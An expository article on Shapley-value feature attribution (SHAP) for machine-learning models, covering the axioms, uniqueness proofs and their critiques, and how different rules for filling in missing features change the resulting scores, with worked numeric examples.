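# Shapley-value attribution (SHAP) for text and multimodal models: assumptions, cost and reliability

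## Shapley values and how SHAP uses them

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. It assigns each part of an input a number for how much that part moved the model's output. This list of numbers is called an attribution. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on the whole input and its output when every part is missing. The rule for dividing this difference among the parts comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people who earn something together might divide the proceeds.

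A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A sentiment classifier built on such a model turns a sentence into a score, say positive for praise and negative for complaint. Suppose it gives "not very good" a score of -9. To find out what "very" contributed, one could delete it and run the model again, but the result depends on what else is in the sentence. "Very" strengthens "good", does nothing on its own, and has a less clear effect after "not". A Shapley value averages the effect of "very" over all these contexts, while a single deletion measures it in only one.

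### The formula and a worked example

In game theory terms, the three words are players. A coalition is any subset of the players, here the words that stay in the sentence when the others are removed. The value function v gives each coalition a number, in this case the classifier's score when only those words are present. Removing a word can mean deleting it, masking it or replacing it with something else, and the choice affects the scores and everything calculated from them. For now, we take that choice as given.

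When player i joins a coalition S, the value changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change is the player's marginal contribution to S. With n players in the set N, the Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over every coalition that lacks i, and |S| is the number of players in S.

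If the players arrive one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that i arrives to find exactly the members of S already there (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Of the n! possible orders, |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! place the members of S before i and everyone else after. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the value in 1953, later described it similarly, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random (Shapley, 1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*).

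Here is a full set of scores for "not very good". The numbers are illustrative.

| Words present | none | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | -6 | 0 | 18 | -6 | -12 | 24 | -9 |

Three words can be added in six orders. Whatever the order, each word keeps its usual place in the sentence. If "good" is added first, then "not", then "very", the score goes from 0 to 18, then to -12, then to -9, so "good" contributes 18, "not" contributes -30 and "very" contributes 3.

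| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "very" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | -6 | 0 | -3 |
| not, good, very | -6 | +3 | -6 |
| very, not, good | -6 | 0 | -3 |
| very, good, not | -33 | 0 | +24 |
| good, not, very | -30 | +3 | +18 |
| good, very, not | -33 | +6 | +18 |
| **Average** | **-19** | **+2** | **+8** |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to −9, the score of the full phrase. The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For "good", it weights the word's contribution to the empty coalition by 1/3, its contributions to "not" and to "very" by 1/6 each, and its contribution to "not very" by 1/3, which gives 18/3 + (−6 + 24)/6 − 3/3 = 8.

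Although "good" has a Shapley value of +8, deleting it from the review raises the score from -9 to -6. Adding "good" lowers the score whenever "not" is present, from -6 to -12 without "very" and from -6 to -9 with it. The positive value comes entirely from the three orders in which "good" is added before "not", when the model is scoring "good" or "very good" rather than the full review.

### The four axioms

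Shapley justified this way of averaging with axioms. He listed conditions that a division of the proceeds ought to meet and proved that only this rule meets them all. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, state the conditions as four axioms, and most later work on explanation follows that form.

Under efficiency, the players' shares add up to the value of the full coalition. Game theorists usually set the value of the empty coalition to zero. A classifier normally gives even an empty text some score, so the amount to divide is v(N) − v(∅), which is how *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states the axiom. If the classifier scored an empty text at +2 and the full three-word text at −9, the three words would share −11.

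Symmetry means that two words get the same score if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how other methods can fail on such pairs, using the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. The result is still certain if either value is hidden, so a method that removes one input at a time gives neither value any credit. With both hidden, the chance of a 1 is 3/4, and knowing either value, or both, raises it to 1. The Shapley value divides this gain of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each. The same problem arises in a review that contains two glowing adjectives, either of which is enough to determine the verdict.

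The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any word that changes no coalition's value. In the example, "very" changes nothing on its own or beside "not", but it adds 6 to "good", so it is not a dummy. A word can also score zero without being a dummy. If "not very good" had scored -15 instead of -9, "very" would raise the score of "good" and lower the score of "not good", and its Shapley value would be exactly zero.

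Additivity means that if one value function is the sum of two others defined on the same players, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the separate games. Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) note in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that when a model combines several others linearly, their attributions can be combined in the same way. For example, if a system averages the outputs of two sentiment classifiers, its attribution for a sentence is the average of the two classifiers' attributions. Additivity is different from efficiency, which concerns the sum of the scores within a single game.

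Each axiom excludes rules that might look reasonable. The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, gives equal weight to every coalition, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order. For "not very good" the Banzhaf values are -18.75, +2.25 and +8.25, which are close to the Shapley values but sum to -8.25, leaving part of the -9 unexplained. Dropping efficiency and keeping the other three axioms gives a class of such rules, the semivalues, whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition.

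A short proof shows that only one rule satisfies all the axioms. Suppose a game pays a fixed amount if every member of some set T is present, and nothing otherwise. Players outside T are dummies and get zero, while players in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the payout equally. Any value function that is zero when no players are present is a sum of such games, with positive and negative payouts, so additivity fixes its scores too. The proof relies heavily on additivity, which is one reason critics have challenged that axiom.

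Shapley's original theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions together always score at least the sum of their individual scores. Text can easily violate this condition. For example, "not" alone scores -6 and "good" alone scores 18, a sum of 12, but together they score -12. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* later gave a simpler proof that holds for all games, and attribution for text relies on this more general result.

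### From cooperative games to SHAP

Statisticians used the idea well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 used it to split the explained variance of a linear regression among the predictors, which measures how useful each variable is across a whole dataset. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the method to single predictions. Their players are the feature values of one instance, and the value of a coalition is the classifier's expected prediction when only those values are known, minus its expected prediction when none are. They assigned an effect to each group of features, divided it equally within the group, and then proved that the result was the Shapley value. Because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, they also proposed sampling feature orders at random. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick published Quantitative Input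 Influence, a related framework with a nearly identical sampling scheme.

By then the field had several other attribution methods with no obvious connection to game theory. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of an input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the layers of a neural network. In a short paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) argued that all of these methods approximate Shapley values or could be adjusted to do so. The next year, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) developed the argument in full and named their method SHAP.

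Their starting point is to treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. They represent the input by a string of ones and zeros, a one for each part that is present and a zero for each part that is absent. An additive explanation model is then a linear function of those digits:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \phi_2 z_2 + \dots + \phi_M z_M$$

Here M is the number of parts, φ₀ is the output with every part absent, and each remaining φ is the score of one part. Lundberg and Lee found six existing methods that fit this form: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and three older methods based on Shapley values. The methods differ in how they choose the φs.

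For "not very good", the explanation model assigns −19 to "not", +2 to "very" and +8 to "good", with φ₀ = 0. With all three words present, it gives −9, which matches the classifier. With only "very good", it gives 10, while the classifier gives 24. An additive model cannot represent how "not" changes the effect of "good", so it cannot match the classifier on every subset of the words.

Lundberg and Lee then ask for three properties. Local accuracy, which is efficiency again, requires the explanation model's output to equal the real model's when every part of the input is present. Missingness, which is mostly a technicality, gives a score of zero to any part that was absent from the original input. Consistency is more substantial. If an engineer retrains the classifier and "very" now adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, its score must not go down. A method without this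 property could report that a word had become less important when the model had come to depend on it more.

According to Lundberg and Lee's first theorem, only one additive explanation model satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and its scores are the Shapley values. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values, including LIME and DeepLIFT, must violate local accuracy or consistency.

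The theorem needs symmetry as an additional assumption. It rests on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, in which efficiency, symmetry and a condition much like consistency pick out the Shapley value. The 2016 paper listed symmetry among its assumptions, but the 2017 paper dropped it on the grounds that consistency already implied it. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it does not. His counterexample is a rule that fixes one order of the players and credits each player with its marginal contribution in that order, as in any single row of the table of orders above. This rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, yet it can give identical players different credit. In the thesis, two features that each score 1 alone and 3 together receive 2 and 1.

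Van Batenburg also finds that the formula printed with the theorem has the wrong weights, although an earlier equation in the same paper has the right ones. In a small case where the scores should add up to 2, the printed formula makes them add up to 1. His corrected theorem restores the symmetry condition, restricts both symmetry and consistency to the parts present in the input, and comes with a full proof. These corrections don't change the numbers that a correct implementation produces, but they change which conditions one has to accept to be committed to those numbers. Sarpong and Commey still repeat the older version, without the symmetry condition.

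### What uniqueness covers

Even in its repaired form, the theorem assumes that every coalition already has a score. Lundberg and Lee state that the result holds for a given mapping from the ones and zeros back to real inputs, meaning a given rule for what an absent part looks like. The theorem gives exactly one answer for each choice of that rule, the parts and the output to be explained, so changing any of them changes the answer.

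Suppose that a different way of removing words lowers the score for "good" on its own from 18 to 6 and leaves every other score in the example unchanged. The sentence, the classifier and the final score of -9 are the same, but the Shapley values become -17 for "not", +4 for "very" and +4 for "good". "Good" previously had four times the value of "very", and now the two are equal. Both attributions satisfy every axiom. The axioms give no reason to prefer one over the other, since they relate the Shapley values to a given value function and don't cover how that function is chosen.

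Lundberg and Lee proposed using the model's expected output given the features that are present as the value function. They approximated it with versions that are easier to compute, but these can give different results. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that studies should report them along with the scores. So the claim that SHAP is the uniquely correct attribution is true only in a much narrower sense than it sounds.

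### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Even if one accepts the value function, there is a more basic objection to the axioms. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept that the Shapley value follows from its axioms but deny that this makes it a measure of importance. They object mainly to additivity. They point out that the sum of two games has no obvious meaning here, and cite a textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

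Without additivity, other rules also satisfy the remaining conditions. One gives dummies nothing and splits the total equally among the other features, which would assign -3 to each word of "not very good". That rule is useless, and Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity is needed to rule it out for models that are sums. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, which is about what most people would mean by its contribution.

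Their counterexample is a model that multiplies its inputs, where the inputs are independent and average zero. Inputs of 100, 0.1 and 1 give an output of 10. If any input is unknown, the expected product is zero, so every coalition has value zero except the one containing all three inputs. For this model, Shapley values therefore reduce to the useless equal split, giving each input a third of 10 whatever its size.

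The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, since the product disappears if any one factor does, but it doesn't help in choosing which input to change. Kumar and colleagues have that second use in mind. Adding 1 to the input of 0.1 raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the input of 100 raises it by 0.1. They make the same point with a single-input model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is 2, against an average of 0 over standard normal inputs, so the input gets a score of +2, even though moving x in either direction lowers the output. Additivity plays no part in that case, because a single input receives the whole amount. The +8 for "good" could mislead in the same way.

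Shapley values also don't match how people explain things to each other. Drawing on work in the social sciences, Kumar and colleagues note that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. Someone puzzled by the score of "not very good" is probably comparing it with "very good", so they want a single entry in the table, the drop of 33 when "not" is added to "very good". The Shapley value averages that drop with the much smaller drops in other orders. The result is -19, a change that "not" does not produce in any order.

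In *Feature Importance*, the statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) challenge the efficiency axiom by asking why importance should add up across features when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. Their subject is the importance of variables in a statistical model. For a single prediction, the second question has a partial answer, because the value is in the units of the model's output and is the average change in that output over the orders in which features can be added. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the first question, citing Kumar and colleagues.

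In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) construct classifiers in which a feature is essential to a prediction but has a Shapley value of zero. These classifiers are counterexamples to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the axioms together ensure that any effect of a feature shows up in its score. The altered "very" above, whose effects cancel, is another. Huang and Marques-Silva report the reply that attribution and the selection of relevant features may measure different things, but they do not accept it as a defence. The reply does defend the Shapley value as an average, but it does not justify reading a zero as "the model ignored this word".

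Defenders of the axioms have a good technical answer to objections about additivity, because the Shapley value can be derived without assuming it. Young's theorem uses a monotonicity condition instead. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that even if additivity is kept, it need only hold among games built from the subgames of the one in question, such as the game with "very" and "good" as players and "not" left out. The derivation therefore doesn't require adding two unrelated models together. These results do not fully settle the argument, because the Shapley value is additive whichever axioms are used to derive it, and it still gives the product model an equal split.

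In 2016 Lundberg and Lee defended the axioms by warning that breaking any of them "would lead to potentially confusing behavior". Sarpong and Commey value them because they are provable facts about a method that hold on every dataset, so a disagreement between two attributions becomes a choice between stated assumptions. Frye, Feige and Rowat call the control that the axioms offer a coveted property, but say the four together are often too restrictive. Their variant drops symmetry so that a feature known to cause another can receive more of the credit.

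Lundberg and Lee also compared Shapley values with the judgments of people recruited online. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and participants had to divide the 2 between the symptoms. In another, three men won money according to the best score that any of them achieved, and participants divided the winnings. The most common answers, among 30 people in the first task and 52 in the second, agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is modest support for the Shapley value as a way of sharing credit, which is what the participants had to do. In the sickness task, each symptom gets a Shapley value of +1 even though curing either one would raise the score from 2 to 5, which is the difficulty that Kumar and colleagues describe.

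## How missing features are filled in, and how that changes the scores

The Shapley formula needs a value for every coalition of features, but most models accept only complete inputs. A model that predicts house prices from floor area, number of bedrooms and location cannot make a prediction from floor area alone. To find the value of that coalition, an analyst has to replace the other two features and run the model, usually many times with different replacements, and then average the outputs. The rule for choosing the replacements determines the value function and therefore the Shapley scores.

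### Lundberg and Lee's approximations

Lundberg and Lee derived the most common rules for filling in missing features through a series of approximations. The input to be explained is x, its values on the coalition S are x_S, and X is a random row of the data. S̄ is the set of features outside S.

$$f(x_S)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]\;\approx\;f(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}])$$

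The first term is the model's output when it receives only the features in S. Most models cannot produce an output from only some of their features, so Lundberg and Lee use a conditional expectation instead, which is the model's average output over all inputs that share the known values. If floor area is the only known feature and it is 4,000 square feet, this is the average predicted price of houses that size. Most of those houses have several bedrooms, so the average reflects the relationship between floor area and number of bedrooms.

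This average is hard to compute because few rows of a dataset match the known values exactly, and even fewer match when the coalition is larger. Lundberg and Lee therefore assumed that the features are independent, so the known values carry no information about the missing ones. Under this assumption, we can keep the 4,000 square feet and copy the bedrooms and location from randomly chosen homes, including studio flats.

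The final step assumes that the model is linear. Averaging a linear model's outputs over many replacements gives the same number as running it once on the average replacement. Each missing feature can then take its mean value, and each coalition requires only one model call.

Lundberg and Lee described both assumptions as optional, but KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator they published with the theory, makes the independence assumption. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP is stated to estimate the conditional expectation but computes the average over randomly copied values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are equal in general only when all the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

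### Four value functions and their many names

Later authors mostly stopped treating these formulas as better and worse approximations of one quantity, and began to treat them as separate value functions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, set them out side by side:

$$\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{baseline}}(S) &= f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})\\
v_{\text{marginal}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\quad X_{\bar S}\sim p(x_{\bar S})\\
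v_{\text{product}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\quad X_j\sim p(x_j)\ \text{separately for each } j\in\bar S\\
v_{\text{conditional}}(S) &= \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\quad X_{\bar S}\sim p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)
\end{aligned}$$

The baseline version takes every replacement value from one fixed row b, which might be all zeros, the average row or, for text, a string of mask tokens. The marginal version copies all the missing features from the same random row. If a house's bedroom count and location are missing, the copied values fit each other but may not fit the house's floor area. The product of marginals takes each missing feature from a different row, so the copied values may not fit each other either. Only the conditional version preserves the relation between the missing features and the ones that stay.

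The names vary between papers, so a paper's formula is a safer guide than its label. Marginal values are also called interventional, off-manifold or random-baseline values, and conditional values are also called observational or on-manifold values. (The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie.) Some papers use "interventional" more broadly. Kumar and colleagues apply it to any method that ignores the link between kept and missing features, including Quantitative Input Influence, which uses the product of marginals. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use it for a family of causal value functions that includes the marginal one as a special case. "SHAP value" is also ambiguous, since Lundberg and Lee's definition is conditional and KernelSHAP's output is marginal.

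### A model that ignores one of its inputs

For example, a model might have two binary features, x1 and x2, and output f = x1. In the data, each feature equals 1 in half the rows, and the two agree in 90% of rows. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

| Value function | Neither known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
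| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal and conditional rows differ in one cell, where only x2 = 1 is known. The marginal version draws x1 from the whole dataset and gets an average of 0.5. The conditional version draws x1 from rows where x2 = 1, and 90% of those have x1 = 1, so it gets an average of 0.9. In the conditional version, x2 therefore adds 0.4 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, for an average of 0.2. x1 adds 0.5 when it is first and 0.1 when it is second, for an average of 0.3.

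The baseline rows show how much a single reference can matter. With (0, 0) as the reference, x1's score is the whole output, but with (1, 0) its score is zero because the reference already has x1 = 1. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the change of reference is harder to notice. A linear model uses height, weight and gender, and the baseline is all zeros. Being male gets a score of zero if men are coded as 0, but -10 if men are coded as 1 and the model's coefficients are changed to keep every person's prediction the same.

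### The argument for marginal values

Many people think it is wrong to give 0.2 to a feature that the model never uses. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same function with two features that are always equal. They conclude that the conditional expectation was a mistake in SHAP's theory from the start.

Their argument uses Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. Learning that a house has 4,000 square feet changes a person's guess about how many bedrooms it has, but typing 4,000 into a model's floor-area field leaves the bedrooms field unchanged. Attribution concerns the effect of the input fields on the model's output, and the fields cause that output however floor area and bedrooms are causally related in the world. The marginal value function is the average output when some fields are set by hand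 and the rest vary as they usually do, so computing it doesn't require a causal theory of houses.

On this view, the software computed the right quantity by assuming that features are independent, though the assumption had been wrongly justified as a compromise. It also follows that researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation were making it worse.

The 0.2 is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to players that contribute nothing, because x2 does contribute in the conditional game. Adding it to the empty coalition raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9. Janzing and colleagues observe that users care about whether the model depends on a feature, and the axiom guarantees zero for a feature the model ignores only if that feature also contributes nothing to the value function, as is true of the marginal one. Chen and colleagues report an example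 on real data in which a model predicts mortality without using body mass index. Conditional values still give body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also object to giving credit to features the model doesn't use. They argue more broadly that the many ways of applying the Shapley value give such different results that its uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless. They prefer the baseline version, for which they prove a separate uniqueness result.

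Janzing and colleagues discuss an example, raised by others, that also counts against marginal values. The model adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. For the input (2, 2) the scores are 1 - p and 1 - q, so two features with the same value and the same role in the model get different credit. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct, because the scores explain a departure from the average, and the feature further from its own average contributes more to that departure. The reply is convincing if the average is the comparison one wants. It also means a marginal score describes the data as well as the model.

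### A model that behaves oddly on impossible inputs

The second example changes the model so that the marginal version looks bad. The two features are now always equal, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally common, and the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\,x_1(1-x_2)$$

The model outputs 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), so it matches f = x1 on all real data. It differs only on (1, 0), where it outputs 11. That input never occurs, so training and testing would not have revealed the difference.

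| Value function | Neither known | x1 known | x2 known | Both known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | -2.5 |
| Product of marginals | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | -3.75 |
| Baseline at the mean (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | -3.75 |

The marginal version keeps x1 = 1 and copies x2 from a random row. Half the time the result is (1, 0), for which the model outputs 11. The other half gives the ordinary output of 1, so the average is 6. The output for the real input is only 0.5 above average, yet x1 gets a score of 3 and x2 a score of -2.5. An analyst would conclude that x2 strongly lowers the prediction, although this has not happened in any real input. The last row shows the scores after the linearity assumption, which changes them again. Each step in Lundberg and Lee's chain is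 exact for some models, but neither of the last two is exact for this one.

Kumar and colleagues describe a realistic case in which SHAP runs the model on impossible inputs. Data scientists often add a column computed from others, such as the product of two measurements. If the marginal version of SHAP keeps the two measurements but copies the product from another row, the product will be wrong in almost every input it builds. The model's output on those inputs depends on how it extrapolates beyond its training data.

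### The argument for staying on the data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) generalises the last example. When features constrain each other, there are endlessly many ways to rewrite any model without changing its output on real data. All these versions have the same conditional values, but their marginal values differ. In the example, the formulas x1 and x2 give the same output on every real row, but for (1, 1) the marginal version gives all the credit to x1 under the first formula and to x2 under the second.

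This matters for audits. Suppose x1 is a person's sex and the other columns predict it well. A developer can replace sex in the model with its prediction from the other columns, and the marginal score for sex falls to zero while the decisions stay the same. Frye and colleagues tested a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the second network's marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks' conditional scores were similar. Kumar and colleagues describe a more deliberate attack, in which Slack and co-authors built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the spliced inputs that KernelSHAP uses.

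Frye and colleagues also measured how often marginal explanations are wrong when the correct answer is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and the correct explanation for an outlier is its first five features. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those five features did not receive the five largest scores. Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Splicing had created new outliers, because copying features from a row with the opposite hidden bit produces the same mismatch that the detector was trained to find.

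The test is strong evidence that the problem is not limited to two-feature examples. Its setup also favours the conditional version. These points are outliers because they break a correlation, and Frye and colleagues could sample the conditional distributions exactly because they had written the formulas that generated the data. With real data, those distributions have to be estimated.

Another experiment supports both sides. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone had used LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated Shapley values from these models' accuracies. The results matched the conditional values of the original model. Frye and colleagues see this as a virtue, and show mathematically that for a perfect model the conditional value function reduces to how well the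 known features predict the label. A critic could reply that if a thousand other models can reproduce the scores, the scores mainly describe the data. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of the retraining method itself, which they find unsatisfying as an explanation of the original model.

### What conditional values cost

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Computing conditional values exactly requires a separate distribution for each of the 2^d coalitions of d features. Chen and colleagues review ways to estimate these values, all of them approximate. Searching the data for matching rows quickly fails, because hardly anyone in a dataset is exactly 5.879 feet tall, and accepting near matches requires a definition of "near". Assuming a normal distribution makes the calculation easy but biases the scores if the assumption is wrong. A generative model can produce plausible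 replacements for any coalition, or a surrogate network can learn to reproduce the original model's output from partial inputs.

Chen and colleagues consider these last two methods the most promising. Frye and colleagues developed versions of both and found the surrogate more accurate and more stable. Each method adds a second neural network, whose errors end up in the explanation of the first. Those errors are hard to check because the true conditional expectations are unknown for almost any real dataset. Taufiq and colleagues say the surrogate is also harder to train than the original model.

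Conditional values have another weakness that better estimation can't fix. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate column changes the scores of all the features. Suppose we add an exact copy of x2 to the first example, where f = x1. The conditional score of x1 falls from 0.30 to about 0.23, while x2 and its copy get about 0.13 each. Together, the two columns the model ignores now get more credit than x1, the only one it uses. The marginal scores of x1 and x2 stay at 0.5 and 0, and the copy also gets 0. Whoever chooses which columns to score can therefore change the result of a conditional audit without changing the model's behaviour.

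### Which question each version answers

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) introduced the terms usually used in this debate, calling marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". As Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) summarise it in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, the right choice depends on the use. A loan applicant who wants to know which entries would directly raise the chance of approval needs marginal values. A biologist studying gene expression in a patient with blood cancer wants to understand the mechanism behind the data, and in that case conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables.

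Michiels and colleagues illustrate the same split with one model, f = x1, in two settings. In court, x1 is whether a convict has reoffended before and x2 is race. A convict who asks whether the algorithm used race should see a score of zero for race. In a hospital, x1 is a high heart rate and x2 is obesity. A patient at risk of a heart attack might want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower their heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

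In the court example, the zero for race shows only that the model does not use the race column. Other columns could still act as proxies for race, as in the census experiment. In the patient example, the question is about cause and effect, but conditional values measure association. They would give the same credit to a harmless symptom of a high heart rate as to a cause of it. Michiels and colleagues accept that causal values would suit the patient better, but use conditional ones because the causal relations are usually unknown.

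They also show how to report both kinds of information at once. When a feature joins a coalition, the direct part of the change comes from putting its value into the model while the distribution of the still-missing features stays the same. The indirect part comes from how knowing that value changes the distribution. In the first example, with 90% agreement, all of x1's 0.3 is direct and all of x2's 0.2 is indirect, so x2 matters only through its link with x1. However, the direct parts are not marginal Shapley values, and they don't add up to the output on their own.

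Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, takes the most relaxed position, that none of the distributions is better in general and "each is the right answer to a different question". The questions are roughly these:

| Version | What a score measures |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The feature's share of the difference between this input and one chosen reference |
| Marginal | The effect of entering this value into the model, with the missing fields varying as they do in the data |
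| Conditional | How much learning this value changes the prediction one should expect |
| Causal | The effect of changing the feature in the world, including its effects on other features |

Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version for studying the function that a model computes and the conditional version for studying the information it relies on. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement, but it doesn't help much when debugging a model like the one in the second example. Someone debugging that model would use the marginal version, and the result would be accurate, because entering x1 = 1 while x2 varies does produce an 11. But the result depends mostly on an input that will never occur.

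### Causal and manifold-restricted versions

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and co-authors introduced in 2020, apply Pearl's idea to the features in the world rather than to the model's input fields. In the first example, the scores depend on why x1 and x2 agree. If x1 causes x2, setting x2 by hand does not change x1, and the scores are 0.5 and 0, as in the marginal version. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 = 1 also raises x1, and the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, as in the conditional version. Asymmetric Shapley values and the related method Shapley Flow also use causal knowledge. Chen and colleagues object that all these methods require a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which, and that no such graph is available for the vast majority of applications.

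Taufiq and colleagues try to keep the marginal version's causal reading without its impossible inputs. Their value function, ManifoldShap, sets the known features by hand, lets the others vary, and then discards any result that falls outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\ X\in Z]$$

In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs determines what belongs to Z. For the second example, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the 11 disappears and both features get 0.25. The scores no longer depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, but a feature can again receive credit because it is correlated with another feature.

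ManifoldShap's scores depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of Z. In the first example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 5% of the data. If Z includes them, ManifoldShap gives the marginal scores of 0.5 and 0. If Z leaves them out as too rare, it gives each feature 0.25, which is further from the marginal scores than the conditional scores are. ManifoldShap does bridge the two older approaches, as Taufiq and colleagues say, but the analyst still has to decide how rare an input must be to be left out.

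In 2022, Yeh and co-authors proposed a different fix, which multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input so that unlikely inputs barely count. Taufiq and colleagues show that this method can give a score of zero to the only feature the model uses. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables and the model is exp(x1²/2), multiplying by the probability density cancels x1, so x1 gets a score of zero.

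### How far the versions disagree on a real model

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, compared seven ways of filling in missing features on one model of house prices in King County, Washington. For one house with 1,360 square feet of floor area, the effect of floor area was -$97,000 in the marginal version and -$316,000 in the conditional version. Over the whole test set, the marginal version ranked the building's grade (a rating of its quality) highest among the features compared, while the conditional version ranked floor area highest.

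The raw scores start from different averages, so Xu and colleagues also compared slopes. For each of 500 random pairs of houses, they divided the difference in floor-area scores by the difference in floor area.

| Missing features replaced by | Mean effect of one square foot |
|---|---|
| Zeros | $95 |
| Mean values | $149 |
| Uniform draws over each feature's range | $170 |
| Marginal draws from all the training data | $172 |
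| Conditional draws from the training data | $234 |
| Marginal draws from a K-means summary | $260 |

The seventh method, TreeSHAP, is a fast algorithm for decision-tree models, and it gave $158. Kumar and colleagues classify its original form as conditional. But in the LSD experiment, Frye and colleagues found that its scores roughly followed the marginal ones, because it gives special weight to the features on which the trees split first.

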